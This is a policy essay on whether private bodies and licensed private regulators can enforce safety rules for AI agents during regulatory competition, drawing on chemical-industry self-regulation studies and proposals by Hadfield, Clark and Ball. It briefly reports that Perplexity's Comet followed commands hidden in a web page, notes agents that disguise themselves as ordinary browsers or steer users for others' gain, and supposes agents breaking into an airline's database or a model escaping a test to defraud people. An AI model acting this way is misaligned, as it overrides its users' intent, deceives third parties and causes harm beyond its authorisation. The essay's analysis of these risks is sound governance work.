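# Can private standard-setters enforce AI agent safety when governments loosen their rules?

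## AI agents, private standards and competition between governments

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things, with little supervision. For example, a system that picks a hotel, pays for the room and files the receipt is an agent, but a chatbot that only recommends a hotel is not. National governments usually set the minimum safety rules for products that can injure people or cost them money. But governments also compete for AI investment, and may weaken their rules or decline to write any for fear of losing it. Private bodies are then the main candidates to set rules instead. Industry associations, certifiers, insurers and unions all write rules for firms they do not own, and some have done so for more than a century. Whether such rules can work for AI agents depends largely on what a private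 body can do to a firm that refuses to follow them.

### Who stands behind an agent

Researchers define "agent" differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined the public documentation of thirty widely used products, each of which had to meet four criteria. The product had to do most of a task without continuous input from the user and pursue a high-level goal, which in practice meant using software tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions. It also had to be able to change things outside the conversation and handle vague instructions across a range of related tasks. Seven of the thirty are marketed for chores such as filling in forms, ordering and booking.

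When a user asks an AI agent to book a flight to Lisbon that lands before noon on Thursday and costs under £300, the agent compares fares, chooses one, pays and forwards the ticket. Four parties are involved in that purchase. A model developer trains the language model. An agent builder adds software that lets the model open web pages and use a payment card. A deploying firm, such as an online travel agency, offers the agent to its customers and decides how much it may spend without asking. The user gives the instruction. One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does with its ChatGPT Agent, but most builders pay to use another company's model. Nearly all thirty products in the index rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

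If the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong month, the model may have misread the date, the builder may have left out a confirmation step, the travel agency may have set the spending limit too high, or the user may have been vague. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that no single actor in this supply chain fully understands how the whole system works. A private standard-setter therefore has to decide whom to bind, because a rule for developers would leave the spending limit to the travel agency, and a rule for travel agencies would not cover how the model is trained.

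Existing law divides responsibility for AI agents in several ways. The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers, and several layers of the Act may apply to one agent at once, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Under *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a customer-facing business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. In the United States, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats a lawsuit by California against OpenAI as a test of whether laws written for human conduct can apply to breaches by models and agents. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Hadfield raises the more basic problem that an airline with a claim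 against the owner of an AI travel agent must first find out who the owner is.

### What the standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* adopts that definition but mentions a wider one that also includes rules from less formal bodies, such as business consortia. The wider definition is more useful here because a union or an insurer can write rules of conduct without being a recognised standards organisation.

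Rules for agents have two purposes. Safety standards serve one of them, which is to stop an agent from causing accidents or breaking into systems. An agent that books travel, for example, must not delete the user's files, force its way into an airline's database or obey commands that a stranger has hidden in a web page. Hiding commands in this way is known as prompt injection. In 2025, security researchers showed that Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, could follow text on a malicious page as if it were an instruction.

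Conduct standards cover how an agent deals with people and firms. It should identify itself as an AI, stay within its permissions and report truthfully what it did. An agent can breach these standards without causing an accident. For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI, and six present themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) also warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and may steer its user towards products that earn more for someone else.

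An outsider can easily check some of this. An airline can see whether a booking request carries a digital signature proving where it came from, though only ChatGPT Agent, of the thirty products, signs its requests. It is much harder to establish that an agent would withstand an attack nobody has yet tried.

Certification is a written statement by an outside body that a firm or product meets a standard. Accreditation is the approval of certifiers by a body above them. For example, a travel agency that wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, hires a certifier. In Britain, the national accreditation body, UKAS, assesses the certifier, partly by watching it carry out an assessment. In September 2025, seven certifiers were close to the end of that process. The certificate covers the agency's management system but does not guarantee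 how its AI booking agent will behave in a given case. Newer private standards such as AIUC-1 aim to certify agents' behaviour, which is harder.

### The chain of enforcement

Some standards need no enforcement. A railway, for example, has good reason to adopt its neighbours' gauge, because otherwise its trains can't run on their tracks. Safety standards are not self-enforcing in this way, because the firm bears the cost while much of the benefit goes to others. Roberts and Ziosi therefore argue that firms typically need regulatory, reputational or commercial pressure to adopt them. A private body that wants to supply that pressure has to write a rule, recruit members, inspect them, publish its findings, punish breaches and, as a last resort, expel offenders.

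Private bodies can write rules for AI agents, and may do so better than governments, since most knowledge of how AI models work sits inside the companies that build them. They cannot make those rules law, but a legislature can by citing a private standard in a statute. In a similar approach, the EU will presume that firms comply with the AI Act if they follow certain standards from the European standards organisations.

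The first limit on private standard-setters is that their rules cover only the firms that sign up, while a statute covers every firm in the territory, including those that would never volunteer. Hadfield notes that private registration schemes for agents can govern only their own members and the parties to a transaction, not third parties. Many firms also do not sign up. The fifty standards experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed described low uptake of international AI standards, partly because industry consortia and government institutes publish rival guidance.

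A private body needs a company's consent to inspect it and sees only what the contract allows, while a state can compel entry, seize records and prosecute people who lie to it. Hadfield points out that an outsider who tests an AI model only by sending it prompts gets an incomplete picture and can hardly tell whether the company later changed the model. For 23 of the 30 agents in the index, there was no public information on third-party testing.

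Publishing information about a firm can hurt it if it cares about its reputation, but only if that information is available. Staufer and colleagues sent companies their entries and gave them four weeks to offer corrections. Fewer than a quarter replied, and only four offered substantive comments. A state can demand the same information and fine a company that omits any of it.

A private body can penalise only its members, and only in ways they accepted when they joined, such as a suspended certificate, a contractual fine or a higher premium. The CMA can seek fines of up to 10% of a business's worldwide turnover for a breach of consumer law without the business's prior agreement, and criminal courts can send people to jail.

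Exclusion is the strongest private sanction, but expelling a firm from a club does it little harm if customers keep buying. Exclusion works when it is enforced by a gatekeeper, such as a port, insurer, payment network or cloud provider, that can keep a firm or product out of a market by refusing to deal with it. Large retailers have acted as gatekeepers by demanding certificates from their suppliers. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that AI has an equivalent, because developers sell the same model into so many sectors that no single buyer has comparable influence. A state can create gatekeepers by law. Hadfield's proposal would legally require businesses to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, so cancelling an AI travel agent's registration would work as an "off-switch" by obliging every airline to refuse it.

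### Why a state might loosen its rules

In a race to the bottom, states weaken their rules to attract or keep business, each responding to what the others do. Radaelli's *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition* explains this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leaves both worse off. In an invented example, countries A and B compete for AI investment worth 4 units. If their rules match, each receives 2. If only one country loosens its rules, it receives all 4. Strict rules spare a country's residents harm worth 1 unit.

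| | B keeps strict rules | B loosens its rules |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps strict rules** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A loosens its rules** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by loosening whether B stays strict (4 instead of 3) or loosens too (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both loosen and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had stayed strict.

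The result depends on the assumption that loosening rules moves a lot of investment. In the table, it moves 2 units. If it moves *m* units instead, a country that loosens gains *m* and loses 1 unit of protection, whatever its rival does, so it benefits only if *m* is greater than 1. If firms choose their locations for skilled staff, cheap electricity or access to customers, *m* is small and neither country has a reason to loosen its rules.

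The historical evidence mostly suggests that governments rarely race to loosen their rules. Such a race requires firms to move in response to differences in regulation, and governments to set their rules with those moves in mind. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed labour, environmental, corporate and banking rules and found that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. The best-known possible example is American company law, where states relaxed their rules to win incorporation fees and Delaware was the most successful. A milder problem is harder to rule out, because it involves rules that were never written and so leaves little to measure. Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, grant that governments may hold back from stricter rules that their citizens want because they fear, perhaps mistakenly, becoming less competitive.

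These studies predate AI agents, and AI only partly fits the pattern they describe. A data centre cannot move once it is built, but an agent can serve customers in a country where its developer has no office. So far, some states have loosened their AI rules and others have tightened theirs.

Competition can also make rules stricter. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect, after the US state whose strict rules others came to copy. A carmaker that wants to sell in a large market with strict emission rules has to build cleaner cars. Having paid for the redesign, it would rather build one model than two, and it gains if its home government imposes the same rule on local rivals that have not yet adapted. In *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, Perkins and Neumayer (2010) found that developing countries that exported more cars and parts to places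 with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves.

Vogel and Kagan list four conditions that favour the effect. The strict market should be larger than the laxer country's own, it should be a major destination for that country's exports, the cost of adjusting should be low compared with the value of access, and the rule should concern the product itself, not how a firm makes it. An importing country cannot easily regulate how steel is made, for example, because steel from a dirty furnace looks the same as steel from a clean one. By this reasoning, a rule that agents must identify themselves should spread easily, because a state can demand it of any agent that deals with its residents. Rules on how a developer must secure its laboratory or test a model before using it in-house seem less likely to spread, because they are more like rules on how a product is made.

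### Who the private standard-setters are

Private rules can also stop a race to the bottom after it has begun, according to work by Debora Spar and David Yoffie that Vogel and Kagan discuss. The bodies that might write such rules for AI agents differ in who pays them and what they can withhold.

| Body | Who pays it | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Union | Workers, through dues | Labour, and its signature on a collective agreement |
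| Certifier | The firm that wants the certificate | The certificate |
| Insurer | The firm that buys cover | Cover, or an affordable premium |
| Industry body | Its member firms | Membership, and a say in the rules |

Private enforcers' incentives depend on who funds them. A certifier that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor, and an industry body will hesitate to expel the member that pays the largest share of its budget. Both are exposed to capture, meaning control by the firms they should be checking. An insurer also collects fees from the firms it assesses, but it pays out when they cause losses it has covered, so leniency costs it money. Unions do not depend on the firm for income, but they have little hold over a company with no organised workers, and a strike costs the employer less when an AI agent can do the work.

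Forestry, clothing and shipping are the natural comparisons because in each, private bodies stepped in where states would not or could not act. Certifiers began overseeing logging when governments failed to agree on a forest treaty. Brands and unions took on factory safety where public inspection was weak. Insurers and unions addressed the condition of ships and the treatment of their crews when owners registered the ships in countries with lax rules.

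## The arguments for and against relying on private bodies alone

Some legal scholars want private bodies to write most AI rules, even where a state could do it. Their critics reply that voluntary rules restrain few firms and can give governments an excuse not to legislate. The best-studied voluntary programme, in the American chemical industry, did not reduce its members' pollution, though it may have reduced their accidents.

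### The case for voluntary standards

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) defends voluntary standards that companies, academics and campaigners negotiate in open committees. An ideal system would be expert, democratic, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce, but these goals conflict. Public consultation, for example, makes a rule more democratic but slower to change. The economist Harold Demsetz used the term "nirvana" fallacy for rejecting a workable arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable one. Mueller and Yoo want to compare real standards bodies with real regulators, and by that comparison they consider private standards the most promising "second-best".

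Supporters of relying on private bodies argue partly that regulators struggle to keep up with the technology. Regulators compete for staff with companies that pay new AI PhDs as much as $800,000, and they learn of new developments late. European officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each AI system would serve one purpose. Then ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and lawmakers had to rewrite the draft to cover general-purpose models. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed duties on developers who used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly matched advanced Western models with considerably less computation, and several commentators said the bill's threshold would already have been obsolete.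 A standards committee can change such a threshold without waiting for a legislature.

In practice, the committees are not always fast. Mueller and Yoo grant that standards bodies recreate many of the delays of government, because they need consultation and consensus for outsiders to accept the result. The joint ISO and IEC committee has worked on AI since 2017, and most of its output so far concerns terminology and how organisations are managed. Speed can also produce bad standards. In the 1980s, ISO designed a complete set of rules for computer networks before engineers had tried them, and simpler protocols that already worked became the basis of the internet instead. A hasty private standard for AI agents could use the wrong measure, as SB 1047 may have done.

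Private standards also cross borders more easily than statutes. A travel agency in Lisbon and another in Lagos can adopt the same standard for AI booking agents, so a developer can build one product for both. Mueller and Yoo concede that a treaty might harmonise national rules more thoroughly, but they expect talks on AI to stall as talks on privacy and data flows have. They also concede that AI needs common rules less than the internet did. Computer networks must share a protocol to exchange messages, but an AI agent can work in one country under rules that no other country follows. This weakens the commercial incentive to adopt a single standard. Governments may also interfere with the committees that set private standards. Mueller and Yoo cite a newspaper report that delegates from Chinese companies at one telecommunications standards body had to prove they had voted for Huawei's candidate.

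Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, relies more on customers. In The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025), he objects that when a US state's law forces developers to change their products everywhere, the state governs people who cannot vote there. He argues that private rules avoid this problem because users who dislike one company's safeguards can switch to another. Firms with better rules gain customers, and rivals copy those rules. He also argues that companies can learn faster than legislatures. Even a small start-up may have more users than Wyoming has residents, so it can test which safeguards work.

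For a traveller choosing a booking agent, this would mean comparing spending limits and security records as well as prices. But Staufer and colleagues' index showed that travellers can rarely see those limits and records, and most rival agents run on the same few companies' models. Customers' choices also can't protect outsiders. If an agent breaks into an airline's database to find a cheaper seat, the airline bears the loss, while the customer may be happy with the fare. Frazier acknowledges that his argument needs a strong market and that companies may keep their most useful findings to themselves. He therefore recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which a government relaxes some penalties for companies that share more information with it.

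### Why a firm would adopt a costly standard

Mueller and Yoo offer three reasons why firms would adopt a standard that costs them money and brings no quick return. If private rules look too weak, governments may impose harsher ones. Firms are already liable under ordinary law when a carelessly designed product injures someone, and a firm that followed a respected standard can cite this as evidence of reasonable care. Finally, firms risk a public backlash if they choose a lenient standard over a stricter one that campaigners helped to write.

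Two of these three pressures come from the state. The threat of regulation is weakest in a race to the bottom, when a government is trying to show investors that it will not regulate. Liability is more dependable because courts can apply negligence law to AI agents without a new statute, though an injured person still has to find out whose agent did the damage. Mueller and Yoo accept that governments should play a supporting role by enforcing firms' promises and keeping the threat of regulation credible. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes several American bills that would go further. They would require or encourage AI firms to have a written policy that takes account of a voluntary framework, which would then no longer depend on private bodies alone.

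Underwriters Laboratories, the American company behind the UL mark on electrical goods, shows how a private standard can become hard to refuse. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded it in Chicago in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who needed to know which wires and appliances were likely to cause fires. No law obliged manufacturers to submit their products, but insurers preferred buildings with tested equipment, and city inspectors enforcing electrical codes looked for a laboratory's approval. Federal rules later came to require that many kinds of electrical equipment used in American workplaces be certified by a recognised laboratory, such as UL.

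UL is therefore good evidence that a private body can write and apply technical rules, but weaker evidence that it can do so without outside help. Its mark mattered because insurers and inspectors could make an untested product expensive or impossible to use. Airlines and hotels do not yet demand an equivalent mark from AI agents that book with them.

### How private rules can weaken public ones

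The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that campaigns for tighter control of the technology industry, fears that weak rules will replace strong ones. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (2025), by Brennan, Kak and Myers West, describes how this happened with facial recognition. In 2019, when campaigners were demanding bans on police use of the technology, several technology companies stopped opposing regulation and began to support mild rules. Washington State then passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that provided for optional audits and consultation instead of a ban. Brennan, Kak and Myers West argue that a weak law like this can be as harmful as no law, because it makes the industry's existing conduct look legitimate.

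They mainly object to a federal statute that would require companies to disclose some information and forbid US states from requiring more. The AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* repeats the objection. Neither text is specifically about private certificates, but one policy can involve both issues. In 2026 the White House proposed a framework that, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, would override US state laws on AI, create no new regulator and rely on sectoral rules and "industry-led standards". Under such a policy, voluntary standards would replace laws that bind everyone.

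Delay can have a similar effect. In 2023, the US Senate held nine closed-door "insight forums" on AI. Kak and Myers West called them a "stalling tactic" that diverted momentum from legislation into an industry-dominated process.

Defenders of private standards answer that companies capture governments too. Mueller and Yoo cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups did. They also doubt that AI companies can act as a bloc, because chip makers, cloud providers and model developers have different interests. But they accept that companies can outnumber everyone else on a committee. If campaigners make up 15% of the participants and most of them object to a proposal, the committee can still declare a consensus after hearing their objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring agreement within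 each group, which would stop companies from outvoting the rest.

AI Now's argument is strongest against laws that block other laws. A voluntary standard can exist alongside a strict statute, as European standards do alongside the AI Act. The danger is greatest when a government cites a voluntary standard as its reason for having no statute.

### Whether private rules survive the journey abroad

The sociologist Tim Bartley questions how far private standards cross borders. His book *Rules without Rights* (2018) examines the idea that large companies can use their supply chains to bring a factory or forest up to global best practice, whatever its local context. Bartley compared results in Indonesia and China and found that domestic law and politics changed the rules in each place. For example, a clothing brand's code may promise workers freedom of association, but a Chinese factory cannot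 fully honour that promise because Chinese law does not allow unions independent of the official federation. An auditor can still certify the factory by accepting a weaker substitute.

Software standards carry over from one country to another more easily than labour rights do. A rule that an agent must sign its requests to websites works the same way in Jakarta as in Berlin. Bartley's finding applies more to standards whose effect depends on local institutions. A certificate for protecting users' data, for instance, gives users less protection in a country where the police can take the data without a warrant.

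Bartley sees more promise in laws that reach across borders. Alice Evans's review of the book in the LSE Review of Books (2018) gives timber as an example. The United States and the EU ban the sale of wood if logging it broke the law of the country where the tree grew. An American court fined the retailer Lumber Liquidators $13 million for selling wood cut in breach of Russian law. An equivalent law for AI would punish companies for selling the services of agents that broke the law elsewhere.

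### Whether states need to loosen their rules at all

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He accepts national advantage as the goal but argues that loosening the rules does not achieve it. In his view, any lead is brief because AI capabilities spread quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that drops its rules therefore gives up lasting protection for a few months' advantage. Abiri also argues that regulation does not slow innovation much, since clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and that weaker safeguards make a country less secure by helping its enemies obtain tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

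Abiri's account implies that a country does not benefit from loosening its rules even when it does so alone, unlike in the example of countries A and B. If he is right, the race rests on a mistake and governments could stop. They may not, because a government that believes its rival will gain an advantage has the same motive to loosen its rules whether or not it is right.

Abiri argues against deregulation, and a supporter of private standards could agree with most of what he writes. Clear private rules may reassure investors too. But his argument weakens one reason for turning to private bodies, the claim that competition leaves states no choice.

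### What happened in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a test of self-regulation without penalties. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, started it in October 1989 to restore the industry's reputation. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

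Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed procedures and left the results to each firm. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a firm could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress annually, and its chief executive signed the report. One board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association did not require outside inspection and had expelled no one for failing to meet the codes.

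King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and because members tended to be large, they owned about a third of the plants. American plants above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to the government. King and Lenox took 246 chemicals from these reports and weighted each by how poisonous it is. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by the difference:

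relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than its peers, and it improved if its score fell the following year.

Large firms, well-known firms and firms that made mostly chemicals were the most likely to belong, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members were also dirtier than comparable firms and tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry, so the programme attracted many of the firms that most needed to change. Evaluators of voluntary schemes usually worry about the opposite selection effect, in which a scheme looks successful only because well-behaved firms join.

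The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but membership did not speed the fall. After the programme began, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 among members. Members' relative emissions also improved more slowly than those of other firms between 1990 and 1996. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms, but this test relied on the few firms that joined or left during those years. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not make members improve faster.

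They blame the lack of sanctions. When outsiders cannot tell good members from bad ones, a polluter can join, share in the group's reputation and escape some of the pressure to improve. Supporters of the programme had hoped that sharing good practice and the fear of embarrassment in front of other chief executives would prevent this, but both were evidently too weak. American competition law also limits the penalties that a trade association can impose on its members.

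For contrast, King and Lenox cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body. It twice gave its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They conclude that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can inspect and punish. This conclusion is plausible, but their data include no chemical firms that faced such penalties, so they could not test it directly.

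### What later studies found

Later research on pollution was less favourable to self-regulation. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to separate the effect of membership from differences between the firms that join and those that don't. They used factors that make a firm more likely to join but should not directly change emissions at the plant under study. For example, as they explain in a working paper on the same question, local pressure to clean up a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make membership more attractive to the company, but would not by itself reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. On average, members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. Emissions across all plants were falling by about 4% a year, so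 the difference was equal to several years of reductions.

The association did reform the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender answered Lenox's criticism by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security programme. From 2005, members also had to get third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Inspection alone was not enough, at least under codes that let each firm set its own targets.

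The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, reports better results. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* lists third-party audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 45% fall in members' sulphur oxide emissions since 2017. But it gives no figures for comparable non-members, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the fall is due to the programme.

Membership does appear to have reduced accidents, though the size of the effect is uncertain. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted 304 accidents at chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, against 1.12 elsewhere, but the firms that joined may have been riskier to begin with. After correcting for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran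 estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents. There was no significant effect on fatal accidents.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to the firm's financial incentives. An accident brings lawsuits and higher insurance bills, and managers can often prevent one by focusing more on safety. Cutting pollution may require new equipment and brings the firm little profit if the law does not restrict the chemical. By the same logic, a voluntary code for AI agents should work best on failures that hurt the firm using them, such as an agent deleting customers' bookings. It should do much less to prevent harm to outsiders, such as an agent flooding other companies' websites with requests.

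Responsible Care is only one programme, and research on voluntary pollution schemes as a whole is divided (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). King did not give up on self-regulation. He wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

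### The disputed questions of fact

Mueller and Yoo, Frazier and King all leave the state some role, so the disagreement is mostly about how much private bodies can achieve when the state does little. It turns on seven questions:

- Are governments really racing to loosen their rules for AI? If they are not, firms still have reason to fear regulation, and private standards have some force behind them.
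- Do certificates change what firms do, or do they mostly go to firms that would have behaved the same way without them?
- Do binding contracts work better than voluntary codes? King and Lenox's explanation implies that they should, and supporters of government-licensed private regulators expect the same of a licence.
- Can private bodies reach firms that leave a scheme or move to a country with laxer rules?
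- Do auditors stay independent when the firm they inspect chooses and pays them?
- Can anyone test an AI agent well enough to certify it? A laboratory can heat a wire until its insulation fails, but an agent will meet tasks and attackers that no tester has thought of.
- Who can keep an uncertified agent out of the market? Insurers and city inspectors gave the UL mark its force, and an agent standard would need gatekeepers with similar power.

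## The argument for private rules backed by a licence or a binding contract

Responsible Care had rules but no way to make chemical companies obey them. Under a middle position in the debate, private bodies still write the rules and check compliance, but enforcement comes from outside the market. A government can provide it by licensing private regulators and giving AI companies a strong reason to submit to one. Companies can also sign a contract that a worker organisation can enforce in court or through arbitration. A licence is only as strict as the government behind it, which is a serious weakness when governments compete to loosen their rules. A contract depends less on how strict the government is, but companies can refuse to sign one.

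### How a regulatory market would work

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worked out the licensing idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the technical skill to regulate AI in detail, while standards committees lack democratic authority. Engineers can settle how to build a safe boiler because everyone agrees that boilers shouldn't explode, but governments are also leaving technical committees to settle legal and political questions, such as whether a hiring system discriminates.

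Their scheme divides the work between the state and private regulators:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, either as numbers (a maximum accident rate) or as principles (public confidence in road safety).
2. Private organisations, for-profit or not, apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Every company in the field must buy regulation from a licence holder, but it can choose which one and can switch.
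4. The private regulator writes requirements, monitors its clients and penalises violations. Its power to do so comes from its contract with the client and from government authorisation.
5. The government measures the results and can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients do badly.

Suppose a government allows AI booking agents no more than one unauthorised payment per 100,000 bookings. One private regulator might scan its clients' payment logs with software, while another might require the user to confirm every purchase. A travel agency could buy either service, as long as its regulator kept its clients under the limit. Hadfield and Clark mainly want to give engineers a commercial reason to invent better methods of regulation, which they think government employees are unlikely to invent.

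The scheme is also meant to stop private regulators from competing for clients by being lenient. Since every regulator must achieve the same outcomes to keep its licence, companies should choose between them on cost and convenience alone. That works if the government can measure the outcomes. It can count unauthorised payments, which are frequent, but disasters are too rare to measure this way. By a standard statistical rule, an inspector who has seen no disasters in *n* company-years can be 95% confident only that a company's yearly risk is below about 3/*n*. To show that the risk is under one in a thousand, a regulator with ten clients would need a clean record of 300 years. For rare disasters, the government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead of its results, which takes technical skill that the scheme assumes the government lacks.

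Hadfield and Clark acknowledge several other problems. A field with two or three companies has too few clients to support competing regulators. This suggests that the scheme would suit the many firms that build and deploy agents better than the few that develop the underlying models. Regulators might also collude with each other or help their clients cheat. But a government would only have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and each regulator would have a motive to report rivals that cheated.

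### Protection from lawsuits as a reason to join

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, credits Hadfield and Clark as an inspiration but drops their requirement that developers take part. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission should license several private bodies, which would publish safety and security standards and audit developers once a year. Developers that opted in and passed would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for injury or loss) when someone else misused their models.

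Ball defends this exchange by comparing AI with electricity and telephones. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. If they could, a company running a general-purpose network would be liable for every crime committed over it. He also considers lawsuits a poor way to regulate, because lawyers and administration take roughly half the money awarded and victims tend to sue whoever is richest. He gives the example of Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a firm deployed Manus and it injured an American, Anthropic would be the easiest company for the victim to sue, even if it bore little of the blame.

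The protection does not cover developers that are reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, nor harm from a developer's own use of a model, such as when a model escapes from a test and defrauds strangers. It also covers only misuse. If a criminal tells an agent to empty other people's bank accounts, a certified developer would be protected from the victims' lawsuits. But if a customer asks for a cheap flight and the agent breaks into an airline's database to find one, nobody has misused the agent, so the developer could apparently still be sued. Ball's design therefore leaves the courts to deal with harm that nobody asked an agent to do, which is one of the most distinctive dangers of agents.

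Ball relies on collective punishment to discourage leniency. Suppose companies A and B both choose regulator C because it is the most lenient. If B's model causes a major harm that C should have prevented, the commission can revoke C's licence, and A loses its protection along with B. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a lax regulator. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

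A rough calculation shows how much depends on the commission. Let *p* be the yearly chance that lax oversight leads to a major harm, *r* the chance that the commission then revokes the licence, and *L* the cost to a company of losing its protection. The lax regulator is the better bargain if

yearly savings from lax oversight > *p* × *r* × *L*

If *p* is 5% and *L* is $100 million, a commission that always revokes creates an expected loss of $5 million a year, which exceeds savings of $2 million. If it revokes in only one case out of five, the expected loss falls to $1 million and being lax is profitable. A low *r* is more likely because the penalty is blunt. A commission would hesitate to revoke the licence of a regulator that had certified half the industry, because doing so would expose dozens of blameless companies to lawsuits on the same day.

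### When the government itself wants leniency

These safeguards assume that the government wants private regulators to be strict. If it is loosening its rules to attract investment, it can set undemanding outcomes, license lenient regulators and never revoke a licence. Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger and cite two examples: the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis and were shielded from liability for their errors, and the underfunded federal supervision of Boeing before two crashes of its 737 MAX. They propose using the fees companies pay for regulation to cover part of the cost of oversight, so that it depends less on government budgets. This would help a government that is short of money, but it would not make a government that prefers weak rules any stricter.

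Ball's design could do more damage in such a country than Hadfield and Clark's. Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, a lax commission would leave companies weakly regulated, but injured people could still sue because the scheme offers no immunity. Under Ball's, the same commission would shield companies from lawsuits while requiring very little of them. Victims would have to prove gross negligence or worse, and could end up with less protection than without the scheme. Ball suggests some softer variants that would limit this harm, such as withdrawing the immunity above $500 million of property damage.

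Foreign governments offer a partial remedy when one government loosens its rules. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to work in many countries, with a licence from each, so a poorer country could benefit from a richer one's checks. This would help in a lenient state if the regulator used the same methods everywhere. But they also expect regulators to tailor their services to each government's demands, which would make regulation less strict in a lenient state.

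### What California enacted

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills that create part of a licensing system without its main incentives. SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 regulates AI auditors in general.

The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) puts the Government Operations Agency, a department of the US state's government, in charge of designating these organizations. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for choosing applicants and the procedures for suspending or removing designated organizations. Grounds for removal must include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. A designated organization may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee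 cannot depend on the result.

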